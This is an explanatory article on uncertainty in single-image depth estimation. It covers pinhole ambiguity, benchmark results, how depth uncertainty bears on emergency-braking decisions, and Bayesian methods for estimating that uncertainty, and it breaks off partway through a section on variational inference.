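# Uncertainty in Single-Image Depth Networks: Bayesian Methods and Safety in Driving and Surgery

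## Why does one image not determine depth, and how do networks estimate it anyway?

Single-image depth estimation, also called monocular or single-view depth estimation, predicts the distance to the surface seen at each pixel of one photograph. The result is a depth map, which stores a distance for each pixel. Cars, drones, surgical robots and augmented-reality headsets all need such distances. A laser scanner can measure them by timing the return of a light pulse, and two cameras a known distance apart can triangulate any point that appears in both images. But a single camera is cheap and small, and sometimes nothing else will fit. *Uncertainty and Self-Supervision in Single-View Depth* (Rodríguez Puigvert, 2023) gives the example of medicine, where tissue deforms, an endoscope moves only slightly between frames and its view is often blocked.

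A single photograph does not contain enough information to determine the distances in a scene. Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus (2014) noted in *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network* that infinitely many scenes could have produced any given image. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed because the data do not determine a single answer. Neural networks still produce usable depth maps because real scenes are far more regular than geometry alone requires.

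### The geometry of one picture

The pinhole camera is the standard model of how a picture forms. Light from each point of the scene travels in a straight line through a small hole and lands on a flat sensor behind it. The distance from hole to sensor is the focal length f, which engineers express in pixels so that lengths in the image come out in pixels too. Suppose an object of height H stands at distance Z, taken along the direction in which the camera points. Two similar triangles meet at the hole, one with sides H and Z, the other with sides h and f, where h is the height of the object's image. Hence h/f = H/Z, or

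h = f · H / Z

Multiplying H and Z by the same factor leaves h unchanged. At a focal length of 720 pixels, a car 1.5 m tall at 20 m spans 720 × 1.5 / 20 = 54 pixels, and a vehicle 3 m tall at 40 m also spans 720 × 3 / 40 = 54 pixels.

The same cancellation applies to the position of every point in the scene, so a copy of the whole scene that is twice as large and twice as far away yields an identical photograph. Eigen and colleagues contrast a normal room with a dollhouse. *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the plainer example of a bare wall that fills the frame, which can look the same from 1 m as from 5 m. The ambiguity goes beyond scale, because a pixel fixes only the direction of a ray and the surface could lie anywhere along it. A painted backdrop could therefore reproduce any street. Most such scenes are physically implausible, as Eigen and colleagues note,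 so a method that has learned what real scenes look like can discard them. Scale is harder to resolve because real rooms and furniture vary in size.

A known length breaks the ambiguity, and it need not be the size of the object. Let a level camera sit at height Y above a flat road. The point where a car's wheels touch the road then appears y pixels below the horizon, and the same triangles give

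Z = f · Y / y

With Y = 1.5 m, the wheels of the car at 20 m appear 54 pixels below the horizon, and those of the tall vehicle at 40 m only 27 pixels below it. The two vehicles have the same size in the picture but sit at different heights in it, and the camera's own height serves as the ruler. (Doubling the whole scene would double the camera's height as well, which is why the ambiguity remains for anyone who does not know how high the camera was.)

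The focal length is another unknown. Through a lens with f = 1,440 pixels, a 1.5 m car at 40 m again spans 54 pixels. A near object seen through a short lens can look the same as a far object seen through a long one, and a network that receives only the image cannot reliably tell them apart. Estimating depth in metres therefore requires the camera's internal parameters (the intrinsics), chiefly the focal length. Either the user supplies them or the network has to estimate them from the image.

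For this reason researchers distinguish metric depth, in metres, from relative depth, which is correct only up to an unknown positive scale factor a and sometimes an unknown added constant b, so that if D is a valid relative depth map, aD + b is too. The survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists many uses of depth in photography, such as blurring the background of a portrait. For these, the order and proportions of distances are often enough, but a car needs depth in metres to decide when to brake.

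### Where the training signal comes from

In supervised training, a network predicts a depth map for a training image, a loss function measures the difference between the map and measured depths, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. The measured depths come from special hardware. Two datasets recur throughout the literature.

NYU Depth V2 contains video of 464 indoor scenes, mostly homes and offices, recorded with a Microsoft Kinect, which pairs a colour camera with a short-range depth sensor. KITTI was recorded from a car that carried cameras and a rotating laser scanner through cities, residential streets and country roads. Neither dataset gives a depth for every pixel. The Kinect leaves holes at windows and shiny surfaces, and the laser reaches only about 5% of the pixels in a KITTI image, all in the lower part of the frame. Eigen and colleagues left the empty pixels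 out of the loss. They also enlarged their training images by a random factor s and divided the depths by s, since magnifying a picture has the same effect as moving the camera closer.

Self-supervised training uses a second view of the same scene in place of measured depths. With two cameras side by side, a distance B apart, a point at depth Z shifts between the left and right images by f · B / Z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. If the cameras are half a metre apart and f is 720, the shift is 18 pixels at 20 m and 9 pixels at 40 m. The network predicts a depth for each pixel of one image, and the training program uses the corresponding shifts to rebuild one view from the other. The loss is the difference in colour between the rebuilt view and the real one. A wrong depth takes colour from the wrong pixel, so on average better depths give a better reconstruction. Garg and colleagues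 introduced the scheme in 2016. In 2017 Godard and colleagues improved it with MonoDepth, a network that predicts shifts in both directions and is penalised when they disagree.

Ordinary video can replace the second camera. A second network then estimates how the camera moved between frames, and the two networks learn together. This makes vast amounts of footage usable, but the scale is lost, because doubling every depth and the estimated motion leaves the reconstructed image unchanged. Before scoring these networks, evaluators therefore multiply each predicted depth map by a factor that matches its median to the true median. A stereo pair avoids the problem because the distance between its cameras is known. Both variants have errors in the training signal, and Rodríguez Puigvert lists three sources of them: mistakes in the estimated camera motion, surfaces visible in only one view, and materials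 whose brightness changes with the viewing angle.

### How to score a depth map

Three measures are most commonly used to compare predicted depth with true depth. In their definitions, y is the true depth at a pixel, p is the predicted depth, and averages are over all pixels with a measured depth.

- Absolute relative error is the average of |p − y| / y. A value of 0.10 means that predictions are off by 10% of the true distance on average.
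- Root-mean-square error is the square root of the average of (p − y)², in metres.
- Threshold accuracy, written δ₁, is the share of pixels for which the larger of p/y and y/p is below 1.25.

These metrics weight errors differently. Root-mean-square error depends heavily on distant pixels, where errors of several metres are common, while relative error treats 20 cm at 2 m and 5 m at 50 m alike. Most recent papers emphasise threshold accuracy, which is lenient. For an object at 50 m, any prediction between 40 m and 62.5 m passes. A δ₁ of 0.98 on a driving dataset means only that the network's predictions were between 80% and 125% of the true depth for 98% of the measured pixels.

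Eigen and colleagues added a scale-invariant error. With d = log p − log y at each pixel, where p is the predicted depth and y the true depth, the error is the average of d² minus the square of the average of d. If every prediction is too large by the same factor, d is constant and the error is zero. On NYU Depth V2, correcting only the average log depth of each prediction reduced their network's root-mean-square log error from 0.28 to 0.22, so a substantial part of the error came from misjudging the room's overall scale.

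### What a driving network picks up

Geometry cannot recover depth from one picture, so a trained network must depend on regularities in its training images. Students of human vision have long catalogued the candidates. Distant objects on the ground appear higher in the picture and nearer to the horizon. They also look smaller, and their texture looks finer. Parallel lines converge, near objects cover far ones, shading reveals the slope of a surface, things outside the focal plane blur, and over kilometres the air adds a blue tint. (In an endoscope, whose lamp sits beside the lens, brightness itself falls off with distance.)

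In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) tested which of these cues MonoDepth uses, with weights trained on KITTI. They expected only two to matter on a road: the familiar size of cars (Z = f · H / h, above) and the vertical position at which a car meets the ground (Z = f · Y / y). To separate these cues, which agree in normal pictures, they cut cars out of KITTI images and pasted them into other KITTI images at simulated distances from 1 to 3 times the original. In one set of pictures both size and position changed with distance, as in reality. In another only the position changed, and in a third only the size.

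When position and size both changed, MonoDepth's estimates followed the simulated distance closely. When only the position changed, the estimates still followed the distance but were slightly too high and more scattered. When only the size changed, the estimated distance did not change, even for a car shrunk to a third of its size with its wheels left in place.

The network must therefore learn implicitly how the camera is mounted. If the car's nose dips, the horizon shifts in the image and so does every y. A network could find the horizon in each image and correct for the shift, or it could assume a fixed camera. MonoDepth does something in between. Van Dijk and de Croon found that the horizon in its depth maps moved only 0.60 times as far as the true horizon in unmodified images, and 0.71 times as far in crops that imitated a tilt of two to three degrees. They found a similar result for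 sideways roll. An uncorrected shift causes larger depth errors for more distant objects. With the 1.5 m camera, an uncorrected shift of 3 pixels would, by the formula, change an object's estimated depth from 20 m to about 21 m, or from 50 m to about 58 m.

The same experimenters pasted in a fridge and a dog, neither of which appears in the training data. The depth map showed flat road where they stood. Adding a dark shadow beneath them, like those under nearly every car in KITTI, made both appear, though the fridge only up to the gap between its two doors. The network also detected a plain black triangle as an obstacle, as well as a car with everything but its bottom and side edges removed. Colour hardly mattered, since converting the images to greyscale raised the absolute relative error only from 0.124 to 0.130, but replacing all texture with flat patches of each object class's average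 colour raised it to 0.244.

The study covers one network and one dataset and does not claim more, but its lesson is general. A cue such as "objects touch the ground at a dark edge, seen from a fixed height" is accurate on the training roads, but accuracy on those roads cannot show how well the cue works when the camera tilts or the obstacle is a fridge.

### From 2014 to the large models of 2026

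Saxena and colleagues predicted depth from hand-designed image features in the mid-2000s. Modern methods start with Eigen and colleagues, who used a convolutional model to learn the features instead. Their model combined a coarse network that took in the whole image with a fine one that sharpened the result locally. It predicted depth within a factor of 1.25 of the true value for 61% of NYU pixels and 69% of KITTI pixels. These were the best results at the time, but using the average training depth map as the prediction for every image already scored 42% and 56%.

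Deeper convolutional networks followed, but each worked only on the kind of scene it had trained on. A network trained on NYU rooms failed on KITTI roads. In 2020, the MiDaS project combined incompatible datasets by using a loss that fits the best scale and shift to each prediction before measuring the error, so the network has to learn only relative depth. After 2021, vision transformers, which relate all parts of an image to one another from the start, replaced most convolutional encoders. Depth Anything (2024) then trained on 1.5 million labelled images and 62 million unlabelled ones, using depths estimated by earlier models for the unlabelled images. Other projects adapted diffusion-based image generators, which give sharper detail but need more computation. By this point, networks could estimate relative depth from almost any photograph.

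Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly aimed to predict depth in metres. Metric3D v2 takes the focal length from the user and converts every image to match one standard camera. Depth Pro estimates the focal length from the image, and UniDepthV2 and UniK3D estimate each pixel's ray. MoGe-2 predicts the scene's shape and a single scale factor separately. In *FoundationGeo*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) replaced that single factor with one for each pixel and trained on 10.2 million images.

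In November 2026, Jiang and colleagues tested the accuracy of eleven such models on 4,406 everyday images from seven datasets, without aligning the predictions to the true depths. The table compares some of their results with those of the 2014 network. The comparison favors the 2014 network because it had trained on each of the two datasets in turn, while none of the later models listed had trained on either.

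| Network | Focal length supplied | NYU: δ₁ | NYU: relative error | KITTI: δ₁ | KITTI: relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen and colleagues, 2014 | no | 0.611 | 0.215 | 0.692 | 0.190 |
| Depth Pro | no | 0.919 | 0.107 | 0.383 | 0.235 |
| Depth Pro | yes | 0.935 | 0.093 | 0.888 | 0.108 |
| MoGe-2 | no | 0.961 | 0.073 | 0.636 | 0.179 |
| MoGe-2 | yes | 0.968 | 0.064 | 0.936 | 0.087 |
| FoundationGeo | no | 0.959 | 0.078 | 0.961 | 0.072 |
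| FoundationGeo | yes | 0.971 | 0.067 | 0.961 | 0.094 |
| UniK3D | no | 0.928 | 0.099 | 0.958 | 0.095 |
| UniK3D | yes | 0.970 | 0.065 | 0.978 | 0.064 |
| Metric3D v2 | yes | 0.965 | 0.071 | 0.980 | 0.052 |

On familiar kinds of scene, then, the best models are off by 5 to 7% on average. The KITTI columns also show the pinhole ambiguity. Without the focal length, MoGe-2 gets 64% of pixels within the threshold; with one correct scale factor per image it would get 98%, because it predicts the shape of the street correctly but not its size. Comparisons that first align each prediction to the true depth, as the survey by Liu and colleagues does, measure only shape, so their much higher scores don't measure accuracy in metres.

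Average accuracy can hide failures on individual images and datasets. Jiang and colleagues count an image as a failure when fewer than half its pixels have predicted depths within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth (δ₁ < 0.5). The lowest failure rate of any model was 7.7%, averaged over seven datasets with equal weight. In 79% of all failures, the shape was right and only the scale was wrong. A model that does well on one dataset can also fail on another. Metric3D v2, the best model on KITTI, had a δ₁ of 0.02 on DIODE, a set of laser-scanned indoor and outdoor scenes, because it overestimated nearly all distances by almost 50%.

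FoundationGeo attributes errors in scale to focal lengths that were rare in training. Several of the harder test sets use focal lengths between about 1,000 and 1,373 pixels, a range its training data barely covered. Adding about 23,000 synthetic images to fill this gap raised δ₁ on DIODE from 55% to 70%. Rendering the same scenes at one fixed focal length helped less on DIODE and slightly lowered the average over all datasets, so the variety of focal lengths mattered as well as the extra images. This is good evidence that rare focal lengths are one cause, but they cannot be the only one, because UniK3D still failed on 91% of the hardest images in HAMMER, a set of close-range table-top scenes, when Jiang and colleagues gave it the true focal length.

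The content of the picture matters too. In HAMMER, a robot arm filmed most of the tables twice along the same path, once with objects on them and once bare. Averaged over the eleven models, the failure rate was 49% on the bare tables and 30% with objects present. The scale of the background improved along with that of the objects, which suggests that these models, unlike MonoDepth, infer scale partly from things of familiar size. However, objects also add texture and edges, and the experiment does not separate these effects. Printed patterns seem to make the estimates worse. In another set of recordings, with posters on a flat or folded board, all eleven models put the board too close, typically by a factor of about two. These recordings had no matched versions without posters, so they cannot show that the posters caused the error.

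Networks can also misjudge the size of familiar objects. In *Honey, I Shrunk the Arc de Triomphe!*, Xiangli, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave MoGe-2 a tourist photograph of the Paris monument, which is 44.8 m wide. The model estimated its width at 18.8 m, although the tourists in front came out at a plausible height. Xiangli and colleagues trace the error to the training data, in which outdoor scenes with true distances come either from laser scanners on cars, which record streets, or from computer graphics. After further training on landmark photographs with distances recovered from map data, the same model estimated 43.4 m. Rescaling the whole depth map to match one known length would fix most of the failures that Jiang and colleagues counted, but it does not work for pictures of this kind, because the near and far parts need different corrections. When Xiangli and colleagues rescaled one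 such depth map to fit the true distance of the background, a person in the foreground came out 3.26 m tall.

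## What does a single depth value leave out, and why does that matter for a decision?

A deterministic network has fixed weights, so the same photograph always produces the same depth map. Rodríguez Puigvert points out that this map doesn't indicate how certain any of its distances is. A pixel in the middle of a well-lit wall and a pixel on the edge of a half-hidden car each get a single number. Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing*, gives a small example in which a network learns a noisy sine curve from inputs between −π and π. Its output follows the curve inside that range but is badly wrong outside it, and a user who sees only the output has no way to notice the error.

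### What the one number represents

Image patches that look alike can have different true depths. One output cannot match them all, so the network can at best output a summary of those depths. The loss function determines which summary.

Let Y be the true depth, treated as random because the image does not settle it, and let a be the output. The expected squared error is

E[(a − Y)²] = Var(Y) + (a − E[Y])²

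The variance of Y does not depend on a, so the expected squared error is smallest when a = E[Y], the mean of the plausible depths. With absolute error, raising a slightly increases the loss if Y is below a and reduces it if Y is above a. These effects balance when the two cases are equally likely, so the best output is the median.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, sets out these results together with a less familiar one. Absolute relative error is smallest at the median of a reweighted distribution, in which the probability of each depth is divided by the depth itself. This favours near surfaces. Take a pixel that shows a surface at 10 m with probability 30% and one at 40 m with probability 70%:

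| Error to minimise | Best single output |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 31 m |
| Squared error of the logarithm of depth | 26.4 m |
| Absolute error | 40 m |
| Absolute relative error | 10 m |

Each of these outputs is optimal for its own loss, but two of them are distances where there is no object. Gneiting uses a simulated asset price to show that a score can mislead when it does not match the summary being predicted. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and predicted the true mean each day, while another predicted 0.05 every day. The constant forecast had the lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the median of these prices was less than half their mean.

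### Two surfaces behind one pixel

Along the outline of every object, a single pixel can cover surfaces at different depths. At the edge of a car, for example, a pixel may cover both the car at 10 m and a building at 40 m, but the training data give it only one depth. Similar pixels are therefore labelled 10 m in some images and 40 m in others. If the two labels are equally common, squared-error training pulls the output towards 25 m, in the empty air between the car and the building. *Mixture density networks* (Bishop, 1994) described the general problem that the average of several correct answers need not be correct.

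Absolute error ought to avoid this. Imran, Liu and Morris (2021), in *Depth Completion with Twin Surface Extrapolation at Occlusion Boundaries*, calculated the expected loss at such a pixel for networks that fill the gaps between sparse laser measurements. The minimum lies on the likelier of the two surfaces, so an ideal network would at worst choose the wrong one. (With exactly equal probabilities, every distance from 10 to 40 m has the same expected error of 15 m, and the loss gives no reason to prefer a real surface.)

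Trained networks behave less well than this. Bian, Xu and Gao (2026), in *Modeling Depth Ambiguity*, found points floating between surfaces in the output of DA3 and VGGT, two recent large models trained with a form of absolute error. They attribute these points to the use of a single output, which can switch from one surface to the other only by moving through the gap and often stops partway where the image evidence is nearly balanced. Both models also output a confidence for each pixel, but this corresponds to the width of a single peak around the predicted depth. That width can grow at an edge, but it can't indicate that there are two separate surfaces.

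To test the explanation, Bian and colleagues modified DA3 to predict several candidate depths per pixel, a design described in the next section. On the NRGBD test set, the average distance from predicted edge points to the nearest true surface fell from 57 to 25 mm. A control network with the same extra outputs but the usual single-depth loss only reached 50 mm, so most of the improvement came from removing the restriction to one depth. However, DA3 and VGGT can combine several views of a scene. In Marigold V2, which works from a single image, the same change reduced a different measure of edge error by only about 7%.

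Glass causes the same ambiguity away from edges. *Inferring Distributions Over Depth from a Single Image* (Yang, Hu and Ramanan, 2019) shows a glass table with a wall visible through it. The tabletop's depth and the wall's are both reasonable answers for the same pixel.

### From a distance to a brake command

Even a perfect single-value summary of the plausible depths does not determine what to do. In decision theory, the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss, which is the loss averaged over the whole distribution of outcomes.

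Consider a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). In a reaction time of 0.5 s it covers 10 m. Braking at 6 m/s² then takes another 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 m, so the car needs 43.3 m to stop. A depth network puts an obstacle at 50 m, which seems to leave 6.7 m to spare. Suppose that the true distance follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around the estimate. The chance that the obstacle is too close then depends on the standard deviation, the typical size of the error:

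| Standard deviation | Chance that the obstacle is closer than 43.3 m | Expected cost of not braking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.04% | 0.43 |
| 5 m | 9% | 91 |
| 10 m | 25% | 252 |

The estimate is 50 m in every row, yet the risk in the last row is nearly 600 times that in the first.

The last column assumes that a collision costs 1,000 times as much as braking. Let braking cost C, whether or not it proves necessary, and let a collision cost L. If p is the chance that the obstacle is too close, carrying on has an expected cost of p × L. Braking is the better choice when p × L > C, that is, when

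p > C / L

With a ratio of 1 to 1,000, the car should brake once the chance exceeds 0.1%, which happens when the estimated distance is less than 3.09 standard deviations above the stopping distance. The car should therefore start to brake at an estimated distance of 49.5 m if the standard deviation is 2 m, 58.8 m if it is 5 m, and 74.2 m if it is 10 m. At an estimated 50 m, it should brake if the standard deviation is 5 or 10 m, but it can wait for the next image if the standard deviation is 2 m.

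This derivation assumes that braking always prevents a collision, but it can't when the obstacle is too close. If the obstacle is really at 38 m, a car that brakes at once still hits it, but at 8 m/s instead of 20, with 16% of the original energy. Strictly, L should be the harm that braking prevents. If harm is proportional to energy, L falls here from 1,000 to 840 and the threshold rises to 0.12%, which changes none of the three decisions.

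The cost ratio matters more, and designers of real systems have chosen very different ones. *Model-based Statistical Tracking and Decision Making for Collision Avoidance Application*, by Karlsson, Jansson and Gustafsson, describes a radar-based system, developed partly at Volvo, that computes a probability from the full distribution of the other vehicle's position and speed. It brakes only when there is at least a 95% probability that avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 8 m/s². *Decision Making for Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Jansson, Johansson and Gustafsson (2002), describes an earlier Volvo test system that waited until the probability of collision was one, whatever the driver did. Under the rule above, a 95% threshold implies that braking is almost as bad as the harm it prevents. This makes some sense because these systems assist a human driver who will usually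 brake or steer in time, they aim only to reduce the speed of impact, and drivers won't accept a car that performs emergency stops for no reason.

With a high threshold, greater uncertainty also makes the car brake later. At 20 m/s, ignoring reaction time, stopping requires a deceleration of more than 8 m/s² once the obstacle is within 25 m. To be 95% sure that the obstacle is that close, the car must wait until the estimated distance falls to 21.7 m if the standard deviation is 2 m, and to 8.6 m if it is 10 m. Greater uncertainty makes the car brake earlier only when the cost ratio is below one half.

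A network could in principle output the one number that the decision needs. Gneiting shows that suitable losses exist for any quantile, so a network could learn to output the distance that has only a 0.1% chance of being too large, and the car would brake when that distance fell below 43.3 m. Imran and colleagues use a loss of this family, which penalises overestimates more than underestimates. If overestimates count nine times as much, the best output for the pixel at the edge of the car is 10 m whenever the near surface has a probability above 10%. But training fixes the ratio between the two penalties, while the relative harm of the two errors changes with the traffic behind and with the choice between a full stop and a slight reduction in speed. The 0.1% quantile is also hard to learn, because only one training example in a thousand lies beyond it.

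A standard deviation is not always enough either. For the pixel with a 30% chance of 10 m and a 70% chance of 40 m, the mean is 31 m and the standard deviation is 13.7 m. A car at 10 m/s, with the same reaction time and brakes, needs 13.3 m to stop. A Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation gives a 10% chance that the obstacle is closer than this, but the true chance is 30%. For such cases, Yang and colleagues proposed that a planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, should slow down if a near surface has a non-negligible probability, even when the expected depth is large.

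### Three claims that need separate evidence

The case for reporting uncertainty rests on three claims, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for the others.

Jiang and colleagues measured failure rates that show depth networks make errors, sometimes large ones. But these errors alone are as much a reason to build a better network as to attach error bars to the present one.

A single depth value per pixel also cannot show which distances are likely to be wrong. A test set can show that a network is off by 7% on average, but not whether its current estimate for a point in front of the car is off by 1% or 50%. A user can recover some of this information by distrusting distant pixels and those beside a jump in the depth map. Developers have often ignored the problem. Valdenegro-Toro listed sixteen real-world applications of computer vision, including driving and drone flight,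 and found no uncertainty estimate in fifteen. The developers of the other, a breast cancer detector, combined three networks to improve accuracy but made no use of the disagreement among them. The list was hand-picked in 2021, so it cannot show how often developers leave out uncertainty estimates.

The remaining claim, that a planner could act better if it had the uncertainty, is the hardest to establish. It holds only if errors vary in size between outputs, the stated uncertainty follows this variation, and the planner has a useful alternative action. Yang and colleagues evaluated the depth distributions instead of testing their cautious planner on a robot, which they considered difficult. *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (Schratter, Bouton and colleagues, 2019) came closer to testing the claim. It combined an automatic emergency brake with a driving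 policy that accounts for uncertainty about a pedestrian's position. This reduced unnecessary braking compared with the emergency brake alone. The result is evidence that planners can use uncertainty about position, though the uncertainty here did not come from a depth network.

### Would a fixed safety margin do?

A braking system could use a single depth value with a fixed safety margin. Engineers would measure the network's errors once, add a generous margin to the stopping distance, and have the car brake whenever the estimated depth falls below the total. Karjol and Alawneh (2026), in *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty*, report that production emergency brakes often rely on fixed thresholds. They simulated 12,000 stops from about 30 m/s, with random variation in speed, tyre grip, slope, vehicle mass and air resistance. Cars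 that began to brake at the mean stopping distance, 79.2 m, collided in about 47% of cases, and reducing the risk to 1% required another 31.9 m.

Their simulation treats the distance to the obstacle as known exactly, so any depth error would add to the uncertainty in stopping distance. The simulated stopping distances have a standard deviation of 12.2 m. When grip and slope are this uncertain, a small depth error makes little difference. An independent depth error of 2 m would raise the combined standard deviation only to 12.4 m, whereas one of 10 m would raise it to 15.8 m.

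A fixed margin also captures most of the benefit of taking uncertainty into account. Suppose that for the obstacle at an estimated 50 m, the standard deviation is 2 m in nine encounters out of ten and 10 m in the tenth. Using the costs above, a car that ignores uncertainty never brakes at this point and has an expected cost of 25.6 per encounter. A car with a margin large enough for the worst case always brakes, at a cost of 1. A car that uses the standard deviation of each estimate brakes only in the tenth encounter, and its expected cost is 0.49. The fixed margin therefore removes about 96% of the original cost, and using the uncertainty of each estimate roughly halves the rest.

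The remaining drawback is mostly unnecessary braking. A fixed margin must be 30.9 m everywhere to keep the risk at 0.1% in the worst case. A margin that varies with the standard deviation is 6.2 m in the nine easy encounters and 30.9 m in the hard one, or 8.7 m on average. A smaller fixed margin of 23.3 m also brings the average risk down to 0.1%, but it leaves a 1% risk in the hard encounter and almost none in the easy ones.

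How much this matters depends on how much conditions vary. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) compares the safe following distance on an icy hill with that on flat, dry pavement, and concludes that few people would want to use a car that always assumed the worst. Designers of emergency brakes accept risks to avoid false alarms. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a monitor that, in trials with crossing traffic, commanded braking in only 1.12% of the 71,497 cases that would have ended safely, but missed 8,387 of 34,663 avoidable collisions. Its designers consider this acceptable for a last resort because they expect the main driving system to handle most such crossings first.

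Methods for varying the margin already exist. *Safe Hierarchical Navigation in Crowded Dynamic Uncertain Environments* (2023) starts with a fixed distance between a robot and the people around it, then adds a high-confidence bound on the error in their predicted positions. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) compares two designs for handling uncertain estimates of tyre friction. One replaces an estimate with a worst-case value whenever its uncertainty exceeds a limit. The other uses the whole distribution to choose a margin. The first design is simpler and needs only a reliable warning that an estimate is too uncertain, but it discards all the information in that estimate.

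The advantage of a worst-case margin is that it does not depend on the network's estimate of its own error. If the network estimates a standard deviation of 2 m when the true value is 10 m, the varying margin shrinks to 6.2 m, and there is a 27% chance that the obstacle is already too close when the car begins to brake. The fixed margin of 30.9 m would keep that chance at 0.1%.

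## How does a Bayesian network attach uncertainty to depth?

A safety margin that varies from image to image requires an estimate of the likely error at each pixel. A Bayesian neural network makes that estimate by combining data uncertainty and model uncertainty.

Data (aleatoric) uncertainty remains even when developers add more training images. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compares it to measuring a table with a ruler, where repeating the measurement doesn't reduce the scatter in the readings. In depth estimation, it comes from noise in the laser scanner, pixels that straddle two surfaces and images with few depth cues. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, expect it to be high for a photograph of a featureless wall and low for a richly textured scene with strong converging lines. It is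 irreducible only for a given kind of input, and adding a second camera would remove much of the uncertainty in estimating depth from a single photograph.

Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about the network's weights. A finite training set leaves many settings of the weights about equally plausible, and these settings may predict similar depths for cars but different depths for a fridge in the road. Adding images of fridges on roads to the training set would reduce this uncertainty.

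De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that the distinction matters because the remedies differ. A human or a better model may still recognise an unfamiliar object that is in clear view, but if something blocks the view, only a new picture helps.

### A loss for estimating the error

A network can estimate data uncertainty if it has two outputs per pixel, a depth μ and a scale for the likely error. The usual derivation treats the measured depth y as a random draw from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which has the density

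p(y) = exp(−(y − μ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

Training looks for the weights that make the measured depths most probable. This is the same as minimising the negative logarithm of the density, which, without its constant, is

Gaussian loss = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ

The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Its density is exp(−|y − μ| / b) / (2b), where b is the scale, and the same step gives

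Laplace loss = |y − μ| / b + log b

For a pixel whose depth is wrong by 2 m, the Laplace loss depends on the scale as follows:

| Scale b | Error divided by b | log b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 4.00 | −0.69 | 3.31 |
| 2 m | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.69 |
| 8 m | 0.25 | 2.08 | 2.33 |

The first term makes the loss large wherever the error is large and the scale is small. Without the second term, the network could push the loss toward zero by predicting a very large scale everywhere. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = |y − μ|, so the best scale equals the error, and the training images need no uncertainty labels. The error at a particular pixel is not available in advance, so the network can at best learn the average absolute error over pixels that look alike. With the Gaussian loss, σ² approaches the average squared error over those pixels.

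Dividing by the scale also changes how the network learns depth. During training, a pixel with a scale of 8 m has a sixteenth as much influence on the predicted depth as one with a scale of 0.5 m, so wrong labels do less damage. Kendall and Gal call this learned attenuation. On Make3D, a small set of outdoor photographs with laser depths, it lowered their network's relative error from 0.167 to 0.149 but left the root-mean-square error unchanged at about 3.9 m. The gain is not reliable, since a similar network that Yang and colleagues trained on KITTI had a relative error of 10.3% with the Gaussian loss and 10.0% with plain squared error.

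Kendall and Gal have the network output log σ², which avoids division by zero, and they use the Laplace form in their experiments because absolute errors usually work better in vision. Both distributions assign some probability to negative depths, which are impossible. For a Gaussian with a mean of 2 m and a standard deviation of 1 m, that probability is 2.3%. *Neuromorphic Monocular Depth Estimation with Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) therefore includes a log-normal version, in which the logarithm of depth is Gaussian.

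The Laplace loss is still standard. The large models DA3 and VGGT output a confidence C and are trained to minimise C·|y − μ| − α log C, where α is a constant. Bian and colleagues show that substituting C = α/b turns this into the Laplace loss, apart from a constant factor and an added constant.

However, the network also learns to predict the scale from its training images, and Valdenegro-Toro points out that there is no reason to expect the scale to be valid outside those images. A network trained without images of a fridge on a road can get both the depth and the scale wrong when one appears.

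### A distribution over weights

A deterministic network keeps the one setting of the weights that training arrives at. A Bayesian network keeps a distribution over settings. Let w stand for all the weights and D for the training data. Bayes' rule gives

p(w | D) = p(D | w) · p(w) / p(D)

The prior p(w) describes which weights are plausible before training, and is often a Gaussian around zero. The likelihood p(D | w) measures how well a network with weights w explains the measured depths. Their product, divided by p(D) so that the probabilities add up to one, is the posterior. To predict the depth y for a new image x, one averages over the posterior:

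p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) · p(w | D) dw

A model with a single weight, w, illustrates this. On a flat road, a point r pixels below the horizon lies at depth w / r, where w is the focal length times the camera's height. Suppose w is unknown and has a Gaussian prior with mean 1,000 and standard deviation 200. A laser whose error has a standard deviation of 1 m measures a point 54 pixels below the horizon at 20 m. The posterior for w then has mean 1,075 and standard deviation 52. For a point 27 pixels below the horizon, the model predicts 39.8 m, with a model uncertainty of 52 / 27 = 1.9 m. After a hundred such measurements, the model uncertainty falls to 0.2 m. The laser's 1 m error still affects every new measurement, and this is data uncertainty.

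This posterior has an exact formula because the depth is proportional to w and everything else is Gaussian. A depth network, however, has millions of weights in many nonlinear layers, so its p(D), the integral of p(D | w) · p(w) over all the weights, has no closed form. Numerical integration is also infeasible, because trying ten values for each of a million weights would take 10 to the power of a million evaluations. Practical methods instead average the predictions from a modest number T of weight settings, and methods differ in how they obtain these settings.

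### Four ways to approximate the posterior

**Variational inference** replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w), typically an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts q until it is as close to the posterior as possible. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log q(w) − log p(w | D) over weights drawn from q. Inserting Bayes' rule splits it into

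KL(q ‖ posterior) = KL(q ‖ prior) − E[log p(D | w)] + log p(D)

where the expectation E is over weights drawn from q. The intractable log p(D) does not depend on q, so the optimiser can ignore it. What remains is the likelihood loss from above, averaged over random weights, plus a penalty for moving q away from the prior.

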